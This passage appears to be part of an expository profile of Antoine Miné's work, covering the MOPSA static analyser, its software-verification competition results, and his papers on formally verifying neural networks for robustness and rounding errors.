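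To make the list of alarms more manageable, Francesco Parolini and Miné developed an analysis that tracks which values a user of the program can influence. It reports only the errors that depend on those values, since an attacker might exploit them. This cut the Coreutils alarms from 4,715 to 1,217 and added about 12 minutes of computing. The other 3,498 may still include real errors, but the analysis has shown that user input cannot control them.

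### Python, alone and with C

In Python, an analyser cannot tell which code a + b will run without knowing the types of a and b at that point in the program. The interpreter first calls a's addition method, if it has one. If it has none, or the method returns `NotImplemented`, the interpreter may try a reversed addition method on b, and if that fails too it raises an error. CORDIS's *Modular Open Platform for Static Analysis*, the final report on the grant, describes the project's formal definition of a realistic subset of Python as the first adapted to sound static analysis.

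MOPSA's Python analysis tracks both types and values. It represents the contents of each list by a single summary variable and stores the list's length as a number, which the numeric domains can relate to other variables. Removing the interval domain turns the value analysis into a type analysis, which is a good sign that the domains are separable.

Its reach was still small in the results Miné presented in 2024. The team analysed 9 of about 500 regression test files from the official Python distribution, because MOPSA modelled little of the standard library, and covered 42 of the 97 tests in those files. Three short performance benchmarks show how much the choice of numeric domain matters:

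| Program | Lines | Intervals | Octagons | Polyhedra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float | 37 | no alarms, 1.5 s | no alarms, 4.8 s | no alarms, 3.4 s |
| fannkuch | 37 | 3 alarms, 0.8 s | 1 alarm, 4.7 s | no alarms, 3.3 s |
| nbody | 66 | 2 alarms, 1.0 s | 2 alarms, 10 min | did not finish |

Many Python libraries contain C code for speed, and some errors arise only when the two languages interact. In one of Miné's examples, a Python program adds 2ᵏ − 1 to a counter written in C, then adds 1 and reads the result. Up to k = 30, the result is correctly 2ᵏ. At k = 31, the C integer silently wraps around to a negative number. From k = 32, the first addition fails with a Python error because 2ᵏ − 1 no longer fits into a C integer.

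Raphaël Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné combined the existing C and Python domains with a new one that translates objects at the boundary between the languages. They ran the analysis on the unit tests of six libraries totalling about 17,000 lines of C and 7,600 of Python. It took no more than five minutes for any library. MOPSA proved between 80% and 99.6% of the checks for C run-time errors in each library, and at least 93% of the checks for Python errors. It proved only 453 of the 1,423 assertions, which state a test's expected result and usually require more precision to prove than the absence of a crash.

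### Comparing two versions of a program

In 2019, Miné and David Delmas of Airbus published a patch analysis. They analyse the old and new versions of a program together to try to prove that the patch has not caused unintended changes in the program's behaviour. One patch to Coreutils changed how a function records a failed request for information about a file. The old code stored −1 − e, where e is the error code, and later recovered e by computing −1 − (−1 − e). The new code stores e unchanged in a different field. Both versions of the function report the same error. Delmas and Miné applied the method to patches of 100 to 1,500 lines from Coreutils and Linux.

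In 2021 Delmas, Ouadjaout and Miné used the same approach to analyse the portability of C programs. Some processors store the least significant byte of a number first and others the most significant, so C code that reads individual bytes can behave differently on the two. In Miné's example, the program places a byte b in the low half of a two-byte number on the first kind of machine and in the high half on the second. It then reads the byte stored first, which is b on both. The analysis uses domains that record which parts of the two machines' memories are equal and which are in reverse order. The team worked with Airbus to apply it to large industrial programs.

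The grant also supported work outside program analysis, including a review of formal methods for machine learning, which CORDIS lists among its publications.

### The software verification competition

MOPSA has competed since 2023 in SV-COMP, an annual contest for software verifiers. Each task in its C categories consists of a program and a property, for example that no signed integer overflows. The verifier has 15 minutes of processor time to decide whether the property holds. The competition's chairs, Beyer and Strejček (2026), explain in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that a correct proof earns 2 points and a correctly identified violation earns 1. A false alarm loses 16 points and a wrong proof loses 32. These rules suit a sound analyser that gives no answer when it cannot decide.

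MOPSA has done best in SoftwareSystems, the category that draws on real software such as Linux drivers, Coreutils and an Amazon C library. It won bronze there in 2023 and gold in 2024, as Miné (2024) announced in *Gold Medal for the Software System category at SV-COMP 2024*. The 2024 entry scored 2.5 times as many points as the runner-up, Bubaak-SpLit. It ran up to five analyses on each task, starting with intervals and moving to more precise but slower domains only if it had not found a proof.

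In 2025 MOPSA came second with 2,086 points to CPAchecker's 2,178 (Beyer and Strejček, 2025, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*). It won again in 2026 with 2,746 points to Symbiotic's 2,614, and gave no wrong answers.

MOPSA's 2026 score is 38% of the maximum, and it depends heavily on a few small groups of tasks. The organisers give every subcategory the same weight, whatever its size. According to the subcategory scores from SV-COMP (2026), about half of MOPSA's total comes from 150 tasks built on uthash, a small library for hash tables. More than a sixth comes from eight tasks on large Linux drivers, where MOPSA scored 14 of the 16 points. Symbiotic got about 70% of its total from the uthash tasks.

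MOPSA also scored highest in the largest subcategory, Linux drivers, with 3,456 of 4,440 points. It scored only 79 of 536 points on the Amazon library and none of the 1,014 points on Intel's TDX module, which helps isolate virtual machines. No verifier did well on that module, where the highest score was 71.

C.TrueOverall, a new category in 2026, counts only answers that a program satisfies its property, across all 36,402 C tasks. MOPSA came third with 20,637 points, behind UAutomizer (25,637) and Goblint (22,673). It made no wrong proofs and used 26 hours of processor time on the tasks it solved, compared with about 200 for UAutomizer. It scored zero in the category for concurrent programs, the subject of Miné's habilitation.

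The team designed its competition entry to prove programs correct. In 2024 MOPSA could not report violations, because an alarm from a sound analyser may be false. That year Miné and Marco Milanese, whom APR lists as his doctoral student, addressed this in two papers on under-approximation, which keeps only behaviours the program can produce. Suppose x lies in [−5, 5] and a program sets y := x + 1, then divides by y. Working backwards from y = 0 gives x = −1, a possible input that is certain to cause a division by zero. By 2026 MOPSA was earning points for finding bugs. It scored 1,442 in the category that counts only violations, which Symbiotic won with 7,833.

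### Still a research tool

MOPSA's developers warn on its home page that the analyser "may not be ready yet for production" and may fail on arbitrary C or Python code. In his slides, Miné also calls it an academic implementation, not one of industrial scale. The reusable domains have made new analyses easier to assemble, as the work on Python and C shows, but the analyses still need expert tuning. To prepare for the 2024 competition, the developers inspected individual tasks by hand to see where they could gain precision, much as the Astrée team had done two decades earlier.

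Such a tool is hard to maintain because doctoral students write much of the code and then leave. Journault finished his thesis in 2019 and Monat in 2021, though Monat, now at Inria and the University of Lille, still represents MOPSA at SV-COMP. MOPSA's publication list includes a January 2025 journal paper on this problem, *Easing maintenance of academic static analyzers*. The platform also has an interactive debugger that runs an analysis step by step, so developers can find where it lost precision. The latest release on the home page is version 1.2.

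## Papers on verifying machine learning

Miné has written two papers on verifying neural networks, both with long-standing collaborators. He wrote the first, in 2020, with Liqian Chen, Jiangchao Liu and Ji Wang, who had also worked with him on the 2014 domain for octagonal constraints with absolute values. According to Miné's bibliography of April 2025, he has published with Chen, of China's National University of Defense Technology, since 2008. Their first joint paper made the polyhedron domain sound in floating-point arithmetic. He wrote the second neural-network paper, a 2021 review of the field, with Caterina Urban. They began publishing together in 2014, when she was a doctoral student working on proofs that programs terminate. In her 2025 habilitation thesis, *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, Urban dates her focus on machine learning to 2018.

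Airbus and the ERC grant behind MOPSA supported the review. Later in 2021, Miné was one of two reviewers of Julien Girard-Satabin's doctoral thesis on machine learning verification, and he sat on the jury for Urban's habilitation. Miné does not give his reasons for taking up the subject in either paper. The people involved and the funding suggest that he came to it through existing collaborators and Airbus, but this is an inference. His LIP6 profile lists papers up to 2026, and none of the later titles mentions machine learning. His 2026 paper with Urban is about the theory of abstract interpretation.

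### Passing an abstract domain through a network

A neural network is an unusually simple kind of program. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a function to the sum. A common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, writes a small network as about a dozen lines of assignments and tests. This program has no loops, so the analysis needs no widening.

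The usual property to prove is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given one. Researchers care about it because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. To prove local robustness, an analyser starts with a box that contains every allowed variation of the input. It computes what each layer can produce from the layer before, then checks whether the output for the right class is always higher than the others.

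Intervals lose precision in neural networks, as in ordinary programs, because they don't record how values are related. Suppose two units both copy an input x in [0, 1], and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but intervals give [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. An analyser that stores each unit as a formula over the inputs computes x − x = 0.

An octagon could also record that two units are equal. But a unit in a real network is usually a weighted sum of many others, which octagons cannot express. Formulas over the inputs can. In one of Urban's examples, two inputs a and b each vary over [0, 1], and the network computes two hidden layers and then two outputs:

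- p = a + b + 4 and q = 0.5a + 0.5b + 3
- r = 2p + 3q and s = p − q
- u = r − s − 14 and v = 0.5r − 1.5s − 8

The hidden values are never negative, so ReLU does not change them. Intervals put u in [0, 10] and v in [−4, 4]. These ranges overlap, so the analysis cannot determine which output is larger and raises a false alarm. Substituting the formulas gives u = 3a + 3b + 2, which lies in [2, 8], and v = a + b − 1, which lies in [−1, 1]. These ranges do not overlap, so u is larger for every allowed input, and the analyser has proved local robustness.

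ReLU is harder to handle when its input can be negative or positive, because no single linear formula then describes its output. The solution is to enclose it between two lines. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is 0 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The straight line between those two points is (x + 1)/2, and the graph of ReLU never rises above it. Hence

0 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The enclosure is loosest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 and the upper line allows 0.5.

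The next layer of Urban's example shows why the upper line should keep its link to x. Let w = ReLU(v), and let the new outputs be 0.5u − 2w + 1 and w. If the analyser records only that w lies in [0, 1], it can only place the first output in [0, 5], which overlaps with w's range. The upper line gives w ≤ (v + 1)/2 = (a + b)/2. The first output equals 1.5(a + b) + 2 − 2w, so it is at least 0.5(a + b) + 2, which is at least 2. Since w is at most 1, the first class always wins.

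### Rounding errors in networks

The second calculation uses DeepPoly, an abstract domain published in 2019 by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, some of whom had earlier made Miné's octagon domain faster. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores lower and upper bounds, both as numbers and as formulas over the previous layer. It substitutes the formulas backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. DeepZ, which the same group published in 2018, describes all the neurons with a shared set of error terms, so that errors common to two neurons can cancel.

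*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that DeepZ and DeepPoly, two neural network verifiers built by others, use Miné's method to make them sound in floating-point arithmetic. He developed the method for Astrée. It widens the result of each operation enough to cover any rounding error, which matters for networks because they add up long sums of rounded numbers. Many other verifiers of the time ignored rounding.

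Singh's group tested both domains on image classifiers with up to 88,500 hidden neurons, which was large for verification at the time. DeepZ could prove local robustness for the largest network within a few minutes. DeepPoly was generally faster and often more precise, and it handled rotated images.

### Checking inputs while the network runs

A proof of local robustness for one image doesn't guarantee robustness for another, and a network in use mostly receives images that nobody verified beforehand. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the verifier on each new input and used the result to decide whether to trust the network's answer.

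They measured the robustness radius, the largest distance from a given input within which the network gives every input the same answer. For images, they measured distance as the largest change to any single pixel value. Their program tries a distance, uses the verifier to check whether the network is robust up to that distance, and halves the range of candidates each time. Correctly classified inputs had a much larger average radius than misclassified ones, including adversarial examples. The radii of correctly classified inputs often followed a normal distribution.

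One explanation for the first observation is that an attacker looking for the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary between two classes, so the altered image is very close to that boundary and its radius is tiny. This fits the results on a small network for handwritten digits, where the average radius was 0.0227 for correctly classified images, 0.0056 for misclassified ones, and 0.0020 and 0.0009 for adversarial images from Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump, two attacks that look for small changes.

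Exact radii take too long to compute while the network is in use. A complete verifier, which can always determine whether the property holds, took 11 seconds per query on a network of about 100 neurons. Finding one radius takes eight or nine queries, or about a minute and a half. The team therefore turned to DeepZ, which gives a lower bound on the radius and takes under a second per query. On the small network, the nonzero bounds were between 44% and 100% of the exact radius.

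The main test used a convolutional network (a design common for images) that classified 98.62% of handwritten digits correctly. The team rejected every image whose radius bound fell below a threshold. A third attack, FGSM, is fast and makes changes of a fixed size, here 0.1 or 0.05. The table shows the percentage rejected out of 100 images of each kind.

| Threshold | Correctly classified | Misclassified | FGSM 0.1 | FGSM 0.05 | Carlini–Wagner | HopSkipJump |
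|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0 | 49 | 62 | 87 | 89 | 100 |
| 0.010 | 3 | 75 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.016 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A threshold of 0.010 looks like a good compromise, though wrongly rejecting 3% of correctly classified images is a bigger drawback than it sounds. Out of 10,000 ordinary images, this network misclassifies about 138. At the rates in the table, the check would catch about 104 of these but also reject about 296 correctly classified images, so roughly three in four rejections would be unnecessary. The error rate would fall from 1.4% over all images to about 0.4% among the accepted ones, which may justify the extra rejections if a person can look at the rejected images.

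The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were much weaker. The networks classified only 65% to 74% of the images correctly, and the method barely separated correctly classified images from FGSM ones. On two of the three networks, the FGSM images with changes of 0.1 had a larger average radius than the correctly classified ones, which contradicts the paper's statement that the first observation held on every network. Liu and colleagues attributed the weak results to the networks' low accuracy. More accurate networks existed, but they contained kinds of layer that the verifiers could not handle.

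The second observation has less support. On 9 of the 34 networks tested, the radii failed a standard statistical test for a bell curve. Passing is also weak evidence, since a test on 100 values can easily miss a departure from the curve. Liu and colleagues hoped to use the distribution against attackers who know about the check and make adversarial examples with large radii, because these attackers would also have to match the bell curve. They built a version of the check that tracks the last 50 accepted inputs, but did not try an attack designed to defeat it. When they mixed valid and adversarial images at random, this version apparently let through 28 of 400 adversarial images on average, whereas its radius threshold alone would have stopped them all.

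The method does not provide the proof of correctness that matters in the rest of Miné's work. The verifier proves a bound on the radius, but a large radius is only statistically associated with a correct answer, since a network can be wrong about an image and everything near it.

### Avionics as the standard

The 2021 review starts from aircraft software, which Urban and Miné treat as a "golden standard" for machine learning. They describe how several tools complement one another. Frama-C checks individual C functions against specifications that engineers write, and a solver completes 95% of the proofs automatically. These proofs assume that the program has no invalid pointers or overflows, which Astrée checks. CompCert then carries the results over to the machine code, but only if the C code has no undefined behaviour, which Astrée also checks. Other tools bound rounding errors, running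 time and memory use. Urban and Miné conclude that a method for safety-critical software should be automatic and sound, including for floating-point arithmetic.

They divided the methods for neural networks into complete and incomplete ones. A complete method can always decide whether a property holds, and it usually gives a counterexample when the property fails. It may have to split a ReLU unit into two exactly linear cases, one where the input is negative and the output is 0, and one where the input passes through unchanged. But 50 undecided units can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, so these methods could take hours on networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons. Most were also sound only for exact real numbers.

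Incomplete methods such as DeepPoly enclose each undecided unit between lines instead of splitting it. They took minutes on networks of that size and often accounted for rounding, but they raised false alarms. They were arguably the better candidates by the standard of avionics, where Astrée is used even though it is also incomplete.

These speeds should be judged by the standards of their time. A common test is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning* (Urban, 2024) describes it as a set of 45 networks. Reluplex, a complete method from 2017, needed hours to verify properties of these networks, and over two days in one case. By 2020, the tool nnenum could verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop.

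### Verifying the whole pipeline

Nearly all this work examines a network after training. Urban and Miné argued that safety-critical uses require verification of the entire pipeline, from data preparation through training to the deployed model. They worried about data preparation because people often write the scripts as throwaway code and barely test them, and a mistake can go unnoticed when the result looks plausible. They found few formal methods for this stage. One was an analysis by Urban and Peter Müller that detects input data a program never uses.

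The only training methods they found aim to make models more robust. Adversarial training adds known kinds of attack to the training data, but gives no guarantee against others. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the error that any allowed change to the input could cause, so it gives a guarantee, but it typically makes models considerably less accurate.

Astrée's proofs are about the finished program, so they do not depend on who wrote the C code or how carefully. Most trained networks have no comparable proof that could be enough on its own, partly because nobody can write down what to prove. The C standard defines an overflow, but no formula defines the set of images that show a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they defined global robustness, which covers all inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one. Their definition needs an oracle that gives the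 right class of every image, and they conceded that the property can hardly be verified without one.

The lack of a specification is therefore a good reason to examine data and training, but it also limits what this can achieve, since careful data preparation and a well-understood training process can still produce a network that misses a pedestrian. The case for examining data preparation is the strongest, because the scripts that do it are ordinary programs with properties that anyone can state. Urban has since worked with Microsoft Research on an analysis that proves a program keeps training and test data independent, because a model looks more accurate in tests than it is when the two mix.

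Some learned tasks do have precise requirements. In the slides for her habilitation defence, Urban gives an example from aircraft landing, where the predicted risk of overrunning the runway should not change if only the altitude of the measurement changes, within a certain range. She has applied an analysis of this kind to an Airbus network that estimates braking distance. For images, Girard-Satabin proposed CAMUS, a framework that uses simulators to specify what a network should do, according to the abstract of LRI's *Verification and validation of Machine Learning techniques*. An engineer can then state a requirement in terms of the simulated scene, such as the position of a pedestrian, instead of pixels. The resulting proof applies to real roads only to the extent that the simulator resembles them.

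Even a precise requirement may take too much computation to check. The fairness analysis that Urban published in 2020, which checks whether sensitive inputs such as a person's age can change a decision, could take days to cover all inputs of a network with 20 hidden neurons. It took about three hours on a network with 1,280, but only for a fraction of the possible inputs. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study by the European aviation safety agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, found formal methods usable for several certification objectives. It tried them on a network that predicts when mechanical bearings will wear out, which was used for maintenance on the ground rather than flight control. The study also concluded that the tools needed to scale to larger models.

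The pipeline argument, which Miné shares with Urban, is a position on engineering practice. Neither of his two papers discusses AI alignment or how governments should regulate AI. On his home page, Miné describes his aim as improving the reliability of software through automated formal methods, and he makes no statement on AI risk. These sources give no basis for attributing a view on those questions to him.

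### The field in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that 8 teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. In 2026 there were 11 teams with 13 tools. As at SV-COMP, the organisers penalise wrong answers heavily, deducting 150 points for each one and awarding 10 for a correct answer.

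The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two approaches the review distinguished. It first computes fast bounds with lines, much as DeepPoly does. If these are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. It runs on graphics processors and supports Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Third place went to PyRAT, an abstract-interpretation tool from the French research institute CEA List, where Girard-Satabin now works. The problems again included ACAS Xu, along with much larger image classifiers and a Transformer for images, all still far smaller than the leading language models. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

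Rounding is part of the reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right, because one had proved the exact property and the other had found an input that violated a slightly different one. In 2026 the organisers required every submitted input to satisfy the specification exactly, and ran it through one fixed version of the software. If the resulting output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer could not overturn another tool's proof.

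Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Many verification algorithms still implicitly assume exact real numbers, while the network runs on rounded ones, so the result in a borderline case can change with the software or the machine. Miné's floating-point method addresses this mismatch.
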